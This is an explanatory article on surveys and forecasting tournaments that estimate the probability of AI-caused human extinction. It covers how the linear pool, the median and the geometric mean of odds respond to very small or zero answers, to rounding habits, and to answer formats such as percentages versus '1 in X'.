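# Very small probability estimates of AI extinction: how reliable they are and how they move a geometric mean of odds

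## Estimates of AI extinction risk and the ways of averaging them

Researchers have asked AI scientists, experienced forecasters and the general public how likely it is that artificial intelligence (AI) will cause human extinction. The answers are subjective probabilities, based on arguments and impressions, because nothing comparable has happened from which to calculate a frequency. Some people give 10% or more, some give 0.01%, and some give zero. Two common rules for combining such answers into a single group figure can produce results that differ by a factor of ten or more, even when applied to the same answers. One of these rules, the geometric mean of odds, is especially sensitive to the smallest answers.

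### How far apart the answers are

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) is a useful source of such numbers because its participants had months to think about them. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran it from June to October 2022 with 169 participants. Some were experts in AI or other fields relevant to threats to humanity. The others were "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions, mostly short-term ones about politics and economics.

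Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results together with FRI, describes a four-stage process in which participants worked in teams to refine their forecasts and written reasons. Good reasons could win prizes. Accuracy was harder to reward, because forecasts reaching to 2100 can't be checked in time to award prizes. For dates after 2030 the organisers therefore used "reciprocal scoring", which scored participants on how well they predicted the answers of the other experts and superforecasters. This gives people a motive to think hard, but it rewards them for knowing other people's opinions, and Hadshar concedes that there is little evidence on whether people who do this well also make accurate long-range forecasts.

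Participants gave the probability that AI would cause human extinction by each of three dates, counting a fall in the world's population below 5,000 as extinction. They also gave a probability that AI would cause a catastrophe, defined as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. The medians were as follows.

| Outcome | Superforecasters (88) | AI experts (29 or 30) |
|---|---|---|
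| Extinction by 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% |
| Extinction by 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% |
| Extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% |
| Catastrophe by 2100 | 2.13% | 12% |

The experts' median for AI extinction by 2100 is about eight times that of the superforecasters. Both groups thought an AI catastrophe was several times more likely than extinction. This may be partly because, as some participants argued, millions of people live in very remote places and an AI would have little incentive to spend the considerable resources needed to kill them all. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that the two groups' largest disagreement, in percentage points, was about AI. It gives median estimates for extinction from any cause by 2100 of 6% for experts and 1% for superforecasters.

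*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the tournament's article in the *International Journal of Forecasting*, reports that neither side materially moved the other in four months of discussion, despite incentives to share their best arguments. For another study, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people because they disagreed. The concerned participants put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%. The term "existential catastrophe" usually covers more than extinction.

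Estimates from other groups widen the range further, though the questions vary. One of the largest collections comes from a 2023 survey of AI researchers. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) compares chatbots' answers with those of the 1,321 researchers who answered the same question. The researchers' median was 5% and their mean 16.2%, and the middle 90% of their answers ran from 0% to 70%. The question covered permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity as well as extinction, so a respondent who expects people to survive under the control of machines could reasonably give a high estimate. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a mean of 50.5% on a similar question, answered by the audience at a Harvard event before it began. Those people had chosen to attend, so their average is weak evidence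 about anybody else's.

The most recent expert estimates concern catastrophe rather than extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) surveyed the institute's standing expert panel in May and June 2026 on the chance that AI would cause the deaths of more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period. The median expert gave 2% by 2100 if AI progress up to 2030 is slow, leaving AI as a capable assistant to human workers, and 10% if progress is rapid and AI matches or surpasses the best humans across cognitive and physical tasks. Comparing these figures with the 12% that the XPT's experts gave in 2022 provides only weak evidence of a trend, because the panels differ and the newer figures each assume a particular course of AI progress.

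### Probability, odds and log-odds

The distance between two estimates depends on the scale. On the ordinary probability scale, distance is in percentage points, so 0.1% and 0.001% are almost the same. The log-odds scale, which uses the logarithm of the odds instead of the probability, spreads small values out.

The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it does not. If the probability is p, the odds are p/(1 − p). A probability of 10% gives odds of 0.1/0.9, or 1 to 9. (Everyday speech often uses "odds" for expressions such as "1 in 10", which are really probabilities. For very rare events the two nearly coincide, since 1 in a million is odds of 1 to 999,999.)

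The log-odds of a probability p are the natural logarithm of its odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). A logarithm turns division into subtraction, so dividing the odds by ten always subtracts ln 10, or about 2.30, from the log-odds. Even odds have log-odds of zero, and anything less likely has negative log-odds, which fall without limit as the probability approaches zero.

| Probability | As "1 in X" | Odds | Log-odds |
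|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 in 2 | 1 to 1 | 0 |
| 10% | 1 in 10 | 1 to 9 | −2.20 |
| 1% | 1 in 100 | 1 to 99 | −4.60 |
| 0.1% | 1 in 1,000 | 1 to 999 | −6.91 |
| 0.01% | 1 in 10,000 | 1 to 9,999 | −9.21 |
| 0.001% | 1 in 100,000 | 1 to 99,999 | −11.51 |
| 0.0001% | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 to 999,999 | −13.82 |

Lowering an estimate from 10% to 1% is a change of 9 percentage points, or 2.40 in log-odds. Lowering it from 0.01% to 0.001% is a change of only 0.009 percentage points, a thousand times smaller, but it is 2.30 in log-odds. On the log-odds scale, someone who makes the second change has therefore changed their mind about as much as someone who makes the first.

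The choice of scale can reverse a comparison. In percentage points, the XPT's experts and superforecasters were much further apart on extinction by 2100 (2.62 points) than on extinction by 2030 (0.02 points). In log-odds, they were further apart on 2030 (5.3) than on 2100 (2.1), because the experts' figure for 2030 is 200 times that of the superforecasters. Both measures are valid. Percentage points matter to a planner who multiplies probabilities by lives lost, and log-odds to a statistician who wants to know how much evidence it would take to bring the two groups together.

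### Three rules for combining answers

Suppose n people give the probabilities p₁, p₂, and so on up to pₙ.

The linear pool is the ordinary average:

linear pool = (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ) / n

The log-odds pool applies the same averaging to the log-odds and then turns the result back into a probability. With L for the average,

L = [ln(p₁/(1 − p₁)) + … + ln(pₙ/(1 − pₙ))] / n

log-odds pool = 1 / (1 + e^(−L))

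This rule is also called the geometric mean of odds, because averaging the logarithms of n odds and then exponentiating gives the same result as multiplying the odds together and taking the n-th root. The resulting odds O correspond to a probability of O/(1 + O).

The median is the middle answer when the answers are sorted by size. If the number of answers is even, the median is usually the average of the two middle answers.

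If one respondent says 10% and another says 0.1%, the linear pool is (10% + 0.1%)/2 = 5.05%. The log-odds pool averages log-odds of −2.20 and −6.91 to get −4.55, which gives odds of about 0.0105 and a probability of 1.04%. The median is also 5.05%, because with only two answers it equals the ordinary average. The two can differ once there is a third respondent. If that person says 5%, the median is 5% whether the lowest answer is 0.1% or one in a million.

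The next table repeats the two-person calculation for answers that lie closer together and further apart.

| Two answers | Ratio between them | Linear pool and median | Log-odds pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6% and 4% | 1.5 | 5% | 4.90% |
| 10% and 1% | 10 | 5.5% | 3.24% |
| 10% and 0.1% | 100 | 5.05% | 1.04% |
| 10% and 0.01% | 1,000 | 5.005% | 0.33% |
| 10% and 0.001% | 10,000 | 5.0005% | 0.11% |

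The choice of averaging rule matters little when respondents roughly agree, since 5% and 4.90% would lead to the same decisions. The gap between the results widens as the ratio between the answers grows. For small probabilities, if the larger answer is r times the smaller, the linear pool is about (r + 1)/(2√r) times the log-odds pool. That makes it 2% higher for r = 1.5, about 5 times as high for r = 100, and about 16 times as high for r = 1,000 (slightly less in the table, because 10% is not very small).

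The two rules differ because the linear pool averages the probabilities themselves, and a tiny answer adds almost nothing to that average. If one of two answers is fixed at 10%, the linear pool cannot fall below 5%, however small the other becomes. The log-odds pool depends on ratios, so each further tenfold cut in the smaller answer divides the result by roughly the square root of ten, a little over three, with no lower limit above zero.

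Disagreements about AI risk are wide enough for the choice of pooling method to matter. The 20% and 0.12% from *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, treated as two single answers, have a linear pool of 10.06% and a log-odds pool of 1.7%. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, the linear pool is the mean of 16.2%, more than three times the median of 5%. The log-odds pool of the raw answers is undefined, because some researchers answered 0% and others 100%, whose log-odds are minus and plus infinity. Kauk had a milder form of this problem when plotting the answers on a logarithmic scale, where zero has no position, and placed everything from 0% to 0.1% together at the bottom of the axis. This is harmless in a chart, but differences within that range can decide the result of a log-odds pool.

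If the respondent who said 0.1% in the two-person example had said 0.001% on another day, the linear pool would fall only from 5.05% to 5.0005%, but the log-odds pool would fall from 1.04% to 0.11%. Defenders of the log-odds pool count this sensitivity as a merit, since a very low answer may come from someone who knows something, but their argument requires the respondent to have had a reason for choosing one in a hundred thousand over one in a thousand. Few people have any practice in telling such numbers apart. In a public survey that accompanied the XPT, the Forecasting Research Institute found that estimates of extinction risk were orders of magnitude lower when people answered in the form "1 in X" instead of in percent. The log-odds pool may therefore be most sensitive to the answers that people find hardest to give well.

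## What an answer of zero or one in ten thousand can mean

A respondent who answers 0% to a question about AI extinction may believe the event is impossible, may put its chance at 0.3% and be rounding down, or may think the question is silly. A pool that averages log odds treats the answer as minus infinity in all three cases. Researchers can seldom tell from the number alone which the person meant, but they can find out by asking a well-chosen second question.

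### Five kinds of zero

Some people who answer zero mean that AI cannot cause human extinction. This is a far stronger belief than thinking extinction very unlikely, because nothing they could learn should change their answer. Under Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities, new evidence multiplies the odds by some number, and zero times any number is zero. To find these people, an interviewer can follow up by asking how likely extinction would be if, in 2040, an AI system controlled the power grids of several countries and nobody could switch it off. Someone who then says 5% did not hold a literal zero before, unless they also consider the scenario impossible.

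Others hold a small positive belief and round it down, so that 0.2% becomes 0%. When people won't state their exact income or assets, the US Health and Retirement Study (HRS), a long-running survey of older Americans, asks them whether the amount is above or below a series of thresholds (Giustinelli, Manski and Molinari, 2018, *Tail and Center Rounding of Probabilistic Expectations*). An interviewer could similarly ask people who answer zero whether the chance is more than 1 in 1,000, and then whether it is more than 1 in 100,000. A "yes" at any threshold would show that the person's belief is positive and give a lower limit for it. Somebody who thinks extinction is impossible would say "no" every time.

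A respondent may also answer zero because the survey accepts only whole percentages. Someone who believes the chance is 1 in 50,000 must then choose between 0% and 1%, and 1% is 500 times too high. Their 0% looks the same as one from someone who rounds out of habit, but asking both again with a blank box that accepts any number can distinguish them. The first respondent will write 0.002%, while the habitual rounder will probably write 0% again.

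Other people write 0% because they reject the question. They may regard AI extinction as science fiction, or think that nobody can put a number on an event without precedent. Either way, their zero is closer to a missing answer than to a probability. A form with the option "I don't think this question has a meaningful answer" would identify many of them. Asking about extinction from another cause, such as an asteroid impact, would help separate the two groups. Someone who only objects to talk of dangerous AI may give an ordinary estimate, while someone who objects to all such numbers will object again.

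Finally, a respondent halfway through a long questionnaire may type 0% without having any number in mind. That person may well write 1% or 5% a month later, so one test is to repeat the question. A quicker one is to ask straight away whether the answer was a real estimate. In *Measuring risk perceptions*, Bruine de Bruin and Carman (2012) asked 1,020 people who had judged their chances of living or dying in the next ten years whether they had given a good estimate or did not know the chances. The study was about suspicious answers of 50%, but the follow-up question would work equally well for zeros.

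A drawback of these follow-ups is that people may adjust their answers to what the interviewer seems to expect. A respondent who hears "more than 1 in 100,000?" learns that somebody takes such numbers seriously.

### One in ten thousand

An answer of one in ten thousand sometimes reflects more careful thought than an answer of zero. A respondent may have reasoned that there is a 10% chance of an AI able to kill everyone, a 2% chance that such an AI would try, and a 5% chance that it would succeed. Multiplying the three gives 0.01%, or one in ten thousand. The inputs may be poor, but the respondent can name them and work out how changing one would affect the answer. If the 2% should be 20%, for example, the answer becomes one in a thousand.

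Other people use "one in ten thousand" as a phrase, like "one in a million", to mean roughly "very unlikely, but I won't say never". One test is to ask how they reached the number, because they will have no steps to describe. Another is to ask for quick estimates of rare events with known probabilities, such as ten heads in a row with a fair coin (about 1 in 1,000) and twenty heads in a row (about 1 in a million). Somebody who answers "one in ten thousand" to both is using it as a phrase. Treating that person's AI estimate as distinct from one in a thousand or one in a hundred thousand would assume more precision than it has.

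A very small answer may also be a mistake about units. A respondent who means one in ten thousand and types 0.0001 into a box that expects a percentage has entered one in a million. Someone reading the data can just as easily misinterpret an answer of "0.01", which could mean 0.01% or 1%. Asking the respondent again in the form "1 in X" shows which they meant.

### What people's other answers reveal about their rounding

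If a survey has no follow-up question, a researcher can sometimes infer how a person rounds from their other answers. Charles Manski and Francesca Molinari proposed this in *Rounding Probabilistic Expectations in Surveys* (2010). A single answer of 30% could be exact or rounded. But if the same person has answered twenty questions, all with multiples of ten, the 30% probably means "somewhere between 25% and 35%". Manski and Molinari replaced each answer with a range whose width depended on how that person tended to round.

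They used the 2006 round of the HRS, which asked people for the percent chance of events such as living to 75, losing a job or the country falling into a depression. Giustinelli and colleagues later sorted the 17,191 participants in that round by the most precise answer each gave. For 51% it was a multiple of five, and for another 26% a multiple of ten. About 4% used only 0, 50 and 100. For only 12% was it a value from 1% to 4% or from 96% to 99%, and 4% gave some other value that was not a multiple of five.

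People's rounding habits are fairly stable. About 80% of respondents stayed in the same category or moved to a neighbouring one between survey waves two years apart, and 78% did so between 2002 and 2014. This stability allowed Giustinelli and colleagues to combine seven waves, with an average of 107 answers per person, and to ask whether people round differently in different parts of the scale. About half do, nearly always by rounding more finely near 0% and 100% than in the middle, so someone who never says 43% may well say 3%. Only about 5% do the opposite.

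The next table gives the shares for questions about the economy, which are the HRS questions closest to one about the fate of the world. It covers 28,172 people. The ends of the scale are below 25% and above 75%.

| Rounds to the nearest | Near the ends | In the middle |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.3% | 0.6% |
| 5% | 24.9% | 7.7% |
| 10% | 49.0% | 59.7% |
| 25% | – | 10.3% |
| 50% | – | 12.5% |
| Uses only 0% and 100% | 8.0% | – |
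| Undetermined | 8.8% | 9.2% |

These figures weaken the usual assumption that a zero on a 0-to-100 scale means "less than half a percent". That is right for people who round to the nearest 1%, but fewer than one in ten do. A zero can mean anything below 2.5% from someone who rounds to the nearest 5%, and anything below 5% from someone who rounds to the nearest 10%, which is the most common habit. From someone who uses only 0% and 100% near the ends of the scale, it could mean an even higher probability.

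AI researchers probably round less than this. In the HRS, people with more education and higher cognitive test scores gave finer answers, for every type of question and in every part of the scale. The classification also tends to overstate how much people round, because Giustinelli and colleagues required at least two fine answers before putting anyone in a finer category. They preferred a range that is too wide to one that leaves out the person's real belief.

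The subject of the question also matters. Answers near 0% or 100% that were not multiples of five made up just 1.1% of responses about an economic depression in the next ten years, but 7.1% of responses about paying more than $8,000 in medical expenses in the coming year. This may be because people can use their old medical bills as a guide, whereas nobody has a comparable record for AI extinction.

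The method needs many answers from the same person, so it can't be used on a survey with only one question about AI extinction. It might work on a forecasting tournament. If a participant answered 0.3% and 2.5% to other questions, their 0% on AI is unlikely to be a rounded 2%.

Manski and Molinari suggested that some people round to keep communication simple and others to signal that they only partly know what they believe. Only the first group has an exact figure in mind, but both groups' response patterns look the same, so the patterns don't explain why people round. Giustinelli and colleagues recommend letting people answer with a range if they prefer. "Between 0% and 2%" would be a more informative answer about AI extinction than either zero or one in ten thousand.

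Giustinelli and colleagues also mention a conjecture by Lillard and Willis that someone who is unsure of a probability may have several values in mind and report whichever of 0%, 50% and 100% is closest to the one that seems most likely. For example, a person might think there is a 70% chance that AI poses practically no risk of extinction and a 30% chance that the risk is 10%. They would answer 0% because the most likely value is practically zero, but their overall probability of extinction is 0.3 × 10%, or 3%. If many respondents reason like this, surveys contain zeros from people who take the risk seriously.

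### When 50% means "no idea"

The best evidence that people use numbers as figures of speech comes from answers of 50%. Surveys about fairly unlikely events, such as dying of breast cancer, had produced surprisingly many answers of exactly 50%. In two studies, Fischhoff and Bruine de Bruin (1999), in *Fifty-fifty=50%?*, traced the surplus to open-ended questions, where people have to come up with a number themselves. Some respondents wrote 50 as short for "fifty-fifty", meaning that they had no idea. The surplus disappeared when the question included a scale showing the possible answers. Bruine de Bruin, Fischbeck and colleagues (2002), in *What Number is “Fifty‐Fifty”?*, looked for a way to redistribute the surplus over other values in data that already contain such answers.

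You can't tell from an answer of 50% alone whether the person meant it as an estimate. In the HRS, 23% of the answers about a depression were exactly 50%, as were 34% of the answers about whether the stock market would rise in the coming year. For the stock market, 50% is a sensible estimate, and many of those people may have meant it.

Whether a "don't know" distorts a linear pool or a log-odds pool more depends on whether the respondent writes 50% or 0%. Suppose one respondent gives a considered 0.1% and another writes 50% because they have no opinion. The linear pool is 25.05% and the log-odds pool is 3.07%, so the 50% distorts both, but the linear pool much more. If the second respondent writes 0% instead, the linear pool is 0.05%, half of the considered estimate, while the log-odds pool falls to zero and the considered estimate no longer counts.

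### The arithmetic of whole percentages

Rounding to whole percentages loses information even when a respondent has an exact belief and reports it as accurately as the scale allows. An answer of k% can stand for any belief from k − 0.5 to k + 0.5 percent. This range is one percentage point wide, except at 0% and 100%, where it is half as wide, but its width in log-odds varies greatly across the scale.

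| Answer | Beliefs covered | In log-odds | Width |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 49.5% to 50.5% | −0.02 to 0.02 | 0.04 |
| 10% | 9.5% to 10.5% | −2.25 to −2.14 | 0.11 |
| 5% | 4.5% to 5.5% | −3.06 to −2.84 | 0.21 |
| 2% | 1.5% to 2.5% | −4.18 to −3.66 | 0.52 |
| 1% | 0.5% to 1.5% | −5.29 to −4.18 | 1.11 |
| 0% | 0% to 0.5% | below −5.29 | unlimited |

The widths follow from the slope of the log-odds curve, which is 1/(p(1 − p)) at probability p. A step of one percentage point changes the log-odds by about 0.01/(p(1 − p)), which is 0.04 at p = 0.5 and roughly 0.01/p when p is small. An answer rounded to 1% can stand for beliefs from 0.5% to 1.5%, a factor of three, while one rounded to 0% can stand for one in 250, one in a million or any smaller probability.

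If one person answers 10% and another answers 0%, the second answer could reflect a belief just under 0.5%, in which case the geometric mean of their odds would correspond to a probability of 2.3%. If the second person's belief is instead one in a million, the pooled probability is 0.03%, about seventy times smaller.

Adding decimal places moves the problem to smaller probabilities but doesn't remove it. If people can answer to the nearest 0.1%, a zero covers all beliefs below 0.05%, or log-odds below −7.60 with no lower limit. A "1 in X" format does better because it has no natural place for a zero. If everyone who says "one in ten thousand" is rounding to the nearest power of ten, their beliefs lie between about 1 in 32,000 and 1 in 3,200. That range is finite in log-odds, though its width of 2.3 is about twice that of an answer of 1% on the whole-number scale.

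### Zeros and round numbers in surveys of AI researchers

AI Impacts, a research group, has repeatedly surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI conferences and journals. In its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, 25% of respondents gave a probability of 0% to an "extremely bad" long-run outcome of advanced AI, such as human extinction, and 48% gave at least 10%. The other 27% answered in between, so nearly half of those who put the chance below 10% said exactly zero.

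The quarter of AI researchers who answered zero do not necessarily consider extinction impossible. Respondents had to divide 100% among five outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad". Someone who gave 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% to the other four outcomes had nothing left for the worst one, and may not have considered it separately. The zeros should not reflect doubt that machines will ever do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, because the question told respondents to assume that this will happen at some point.

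AI Impacts also asked some of the same researchers directly for the probability of extinction or disempowerment. The median was 5%, but the summary doesn't give the share of zeros. AI Impacts' *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* (2023) charts every person's answer to the five-outcome question, sorted by the probability given to the worst outcome. It warns that the software may have distorted or dropped some columns, so the chart is a poor basis for counting answers.

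*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports that between 38% and 51% of the 2,778 researchers surveyed in 2023 gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. Kauk found that the 5th percentile of the 1,321 answers to the direct question was 0%. If that is an exact zero and not a rounded one, at least 5% of those researchers, or about 66 people, answered zero, and the true share could be much higher. They could type any number, so the scale did not force them to answer zero.

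AI Impacts ran the latest round in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article in a Hungarian financial newspaper, 1,580 researchers remained after AI Impacts removed people it had invited by mistake. Of the 1,489 answers to three versions of the extinction question, 51% put the probability at 10% or more, and 26% put it at 25% or more. The other 49% were below 10%, but the article doesn't break them down further.

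Neither the 2022 summary nor Portfolio gives the smallest answer above zero or the number of people who answered exactly 1%, 5% or 10%. AI Impacts has released the anonymised 2022 responses, and in December 2024 it announced a reanalysis of the 2023 survey with open-source code, so it should be possible to find these figures.

The published medians suggest that answers cluster at round numbers. In the five-outcome question of 2022, the medians were 10%, 20%, 15%, 10% and 5%, all multiples of five. The median for the general extinction question doubled from 5% in 2023 to 10% in the latest round, while the mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. If few researchers give answers between 5% and 10%, a small change in opinion can produce such a jump, because the median moves from 5% to 10% as soon as more than half of them answer 10% or more. Rounding therefore affects the median too, though its effect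 there is bounded, unlike in a log-odds pool.

### The smallest answer that a scale accepts

Before reading anything into a zero, or into its absence, one has to know what else the respondent could have entered.

| Survey | Form of the answer | Smallest answer above zero |
|---|---|---|
| Health and Retirement Study | Percent chance from 0 to 100 | 1% |
| Audience survey at Harvard, 2026 | Seven ranges | None: the lowest range is "under 5%" |
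| AI Impacts, 2023, direct question | Any number | No known floor |
| Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament | Numerical forecast | 0.0001% or lower |

The entry for the tournament is an inference from the superforecasters' median of 0.0001% for AI extinction by 2030, which was possible only if the form accepted answers at least that small. The table omits the floors on public forecasting platforms such as Metaculus because they still need checking against each platform's own rules. A platform can change its floor, so the relevant floor is the one on the day of the forecast.

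The lowest choice in the Harvard survey, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, was "Under 5% (very unlikely or impossible)". Greg Kestin and Nate Soares, who ran the survey, counted everyone who picked it as 2.5%. They wanted a form that a general audience could fill in quickly, and the loss of precision is small for an audience with a median near 50%. It would be severe among sceptics, because someone who believes the chance is one in ten thousand would be counted at 250 times that figure, the same as people who believe it is 4% or zero.

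## How question wording and answer format change small answers

The Forecasting Research Institute ran a public survey alongside the XPT and found how much the form of a question can matter. Asked for a percentage, the 912 college graduates surveyed gave a median of 2% for human extinction caused by AI by 2100, between the superforecasters' 0.38% and the AI experts' 3%. The institute then questioned the same sample again in a different format. It showed them ten events with known probabilities, such as a tossed coin landing tails (1 in 2), death by lightning over a lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million), and then asked them to fill in the X in a "1 in X" chance of extinction.

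| Extinction by 2100 | Median in percent | Median as "1 in X", with examples | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caused by AI | 2% (1 in 50) | 1 in 30 million | 600,000-fold |
| From any cause | 5% (1 in 20) | 1 in 15 million | 750,000-fold |

For AI, the fall is 13.3 in log-odds. By comparison, the XPT's experts and superforecasters differed by 2.1 on the same question after four months of debate.

The ratio of the median for AI extinction to the median for extinction from any cause hardly changed between the two forms. It was two-fifths when people answered in percentages and half on the second form. Ratios of medians don't show what any one person thought, but these suggest that the public had a fairly steady idea of AI's share of the total risk and almost no idea of how large the total is.

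Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, gives a similar explanation in an interview, Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. He says that people who name a low probability often don't know the difference between 2% and 1 in 300,000, because few everyday events are that rare. He adds that the result should make people cautious about taking the tournament's own figures at face value, since members of the public gave similar figures before they saw the second form.

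### The format or the examples

The second form differed from the first in at least three ways. It used "1 in X" instead of percentages, it supplied examples, and it reached people who had already answered once. A second request may itself suggest to people that their first answer was wrong. The survey therefore can't show which of these changes caused the fall. Even without the third difference, half of the necessary comparisons are missing:

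| Median for AI extinction | No examples | Ten examples |
|---|---|---|
| Percent | 2% | No data |
| "1 in X" | No data | 1 in 30 million |

A researcher could fill the gaps with three more groups. One would see the same rare events with their chances in percent (0.0003% for lightning), another would get a blank "1 in X" with no examples, and a third would see only common events, such as a die landing on five (1 in 6). If the third group's answers stayed high, the rare examples would be the likely cause of the fall.

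Some evidence suggests that the examples matter. In later work with the public, the institute removed the rarest events from the list, and several people chose the lowest probability still on it. Karger thinks these people may have a poor grasp of small numbers, or may only be trying to tell the researchers that they think the risk is very low. If the second explanation is right, their answer means "as unlikely as anything on your list", and the number they give depends on which events the list includes.

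Examples don't always lower people's answers. When Karger asked Luisa Rodriguez, his interviewer, for the chance that an American dies of a bee or wasp sting, she guessed lower than 1 in a million. He told her that the figure for lightning was about 1 in 300,000. She reasoned that stings probably kill more people than lightning does and raised her estimate at least fourteenfold, to 1 in 70,000, close to the 1 in 50,000 that Karger gave as the answer. Her estimate rose because she had started too low and knew something about how stings compare with lightning. People have no such knowledge when they compare AI extinction with an example.

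The evidence about format is better. *Experimental Tests of Risk Ladders in the Elicitation of Perceived Likelihood* (Persoskie and Downs, 2015) describes three experiments on estimates of hazards. A risk ladder is a list of known risks in order of size, which people can use to place an unfamiliar one. Researchers had studied ladders as a way to explain risks, but not as an aid for people giving estimates. Participants answered on different numerical scales, including "1 in x" and "x in 100,000". Some participants in the first experiment saw a ladder, and some in the other two saw a set of comparison risks.

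The scale strongly affected the size of the estimates. The ladder and the comparison risks did not weaken that effect, so two people who saw the same lightning figure would still tend to give different answers if one had to write "1 in x" and the other "x in 100,000". This makes it unlikely that the examples alone produced the 600,000-fold fall. But this finding doesn't show that the format could have produced most of the fall, because the experiments covered familiar hazards and did not compare percentages with "1 in X" for an unprecedented event.

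The comparison risks did tend to reduce gross overestimates of rare events, while estimates for more common hazards changed less. The researchers could tell that an estimate was too high because they had statistics for the hazard. Nobody has statistics for AI extinction, so someone defending the figure of 1 in 30 million could argue, but not show, that the XPT's examples likewise corrected an absurdly high 2%. A list of rare events encourages people to treat the next event as rare too, which improves the answer only if that event really is rare.

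Persoskie and Downs also tested whether the comparisons made people's numbers agree better with their ratings on other kinds of scale. If the comparisons helped people express what they believe, those who rated a hazard as more likely should have more consistently given it higher numbers. They found no evidence of this.

### Why "1 in X" draws smaller numbers

Part of the explanation may be that a chance seems larger when written as "1 in X" than in another form. Pighin et al. (2023) review several experiments with this result. More people said they would cancel a trip when the chance of catching a disease was "1 in 13" than when it was "10 in 130". More people wanted a lottery ticket with a "1 in 27" chance of winning than one with a chance of "37 in 1000" or "3.7%". *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) reports that people generally see a percentage, such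 as "5%", as less risky than the equivalent frequency, "1 in 20".

These experiments gave people a number and measured their reaction, whereas respondents to a survey about AI extinction start with a feeling and look for a number to fit it. If 1 in 1,000 sounds more alarming than 0.1%, someone who wants to convey "very unlikely" will be content with 0.1% on a form that asks for a percentage. On a form that asks for "1 in X", the same person may express the same feeling as 1 in 100,000 or 1 in a million, which is 100 or 1,000 times lower.

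Slovic, Monahan and MacGregor (2000), in *Violence Risk Assessment and Risk Communication*, found both halves of this pattern in the same group of professionals. They gave forensic psychologists and psychiatrists case summaries of psychiatric patients and asked how likely each patient was to harm someone within six months of leaving hospital. The clinicians gave lower estimates as frequencies ("10 out of 100") than as probabilities ("10%"). But at any given likelihood, they judged the patient more dangerous if they had expressed that likelihood as a frequency. Slovic and colleagues attribute the higher danger judgments to the more frightening images that frequencies bring to mind.

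In the same study, the clinicians judged patients less likely to be violent when the scale offered finer distinctions among small probabilities. Teaching them how to make such judgments did not remove the effect. Respondents seem to treat the printed scale as a hint about which answers are normal, so someone who wants to say "fairly low" picks a point fairly low on the scale, whatever number is printed there.

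Adding small values to a coarse scale may itself influence people's answers. *A New Scale for Assessing Perceptions of Chance* (Woloshin, Schwartz and colleagues, 2000) describes a scale from 0% to 100% on which a picture of a magnifying glass expands the part between 0% and 1%, with logarithmic spacing, so that someone who believes in a 1 in 10,000 chance can mark it. But the magnifying glass also draws attention to the region below 1%, and some people who would otherwise have said 2% may choose an answer there.

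Asking for frequencies instead of percentages doesn't always let people give smaller answers. *End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale* describes an experiment that randomly assigned people in Scotland to one of three formats for judging the chance of an avalanche: a percentage, a number of slopes out of 100, or a number of days out of 100. Random assignment, which the XPT comparison lacked, makes differences between the formats much easier to interpret. But all three formats used a slider that accepted only whole numbers from 0 to 100, so the smallest possible answer above zero was always 1 in 100. A similar experiment on AI extinction would need scales that go much lower.

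The size of the numbers in a question can also affect the answer, even when the probability stays the same. Price and Matthews (2009), in *From group diffusion to ratio bias*, replicated an earlier finding that people think a threat is less likely to strike them when more people are exposed to it, even if the question states the probability. A question that mentions eight billion people might therefore get different answers from one that mentions only "humanity", although extinction would kill everyone in either case.

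### Reference figures and lists of alternatives

A single reference figure can shift a whole set of estimates. In *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events*, Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues (1978) asked people to estimate how many Americans die each year from each of about forty causes. As a starting point, the researchers told one group that motor vehicle accidents kill about 50,000 people a year, and told another that electrocution kills about 1,000. Both figures were correct at the time, but the group given the electrocution figure generally gave lower estimates for the other causes.

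Such a figure informs people as well as influencing them, so it isn't wrong for them to respond to it, but two accurate figures led to different answers. For the same reason, answers about AI extinction would probably differ between a questionnaire that mentions a well-known researcher's 10% estimate and one that mentions the chance of death by lightning, even though both statements would be true.

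The number of outcomes a question lists also affects the answers. Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, found that people who divide probability among several outcomes lean towards equal shares. They suggest that people typically start by giving every listed outcome the same probability and then adjust too little. Splitting one outcome into two therefore raises the combined probability it receives.

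Even a slight pull toward the equal share is enough to outweigh a small believed probability. Suppose, for illustration, that people report a weighted average, with a weight of 10% on the equal share and 90% on what they believe. The equal share is 50% for a yes-or-no question, 20% for a list of five outcomes and 5% for a list of twenty, so it contributes 5, 2 and 0.5 percentage points to the answer.

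| Belief | Answer with 2 outcomes | With 5 outcomes | With 20 outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 23% | 20% | 18.5% |
| 0.1% | 5.09% | 2.09% | 0.59% |
| 1 in a million | 5.00% | 2.00% | 0.50% |

The person who believes 20% gives much the same answer each time. The other two people's answers depend almost entirely on the length of the list, and the thousandfold difference between their beliefs nearly disappears from their answers. The example doesn't describe everyone, because many people answer exactly zero, which a weighted average of this kind can never produce. But it shows how a public median of 2% could come from people whose considered belief is far lower.

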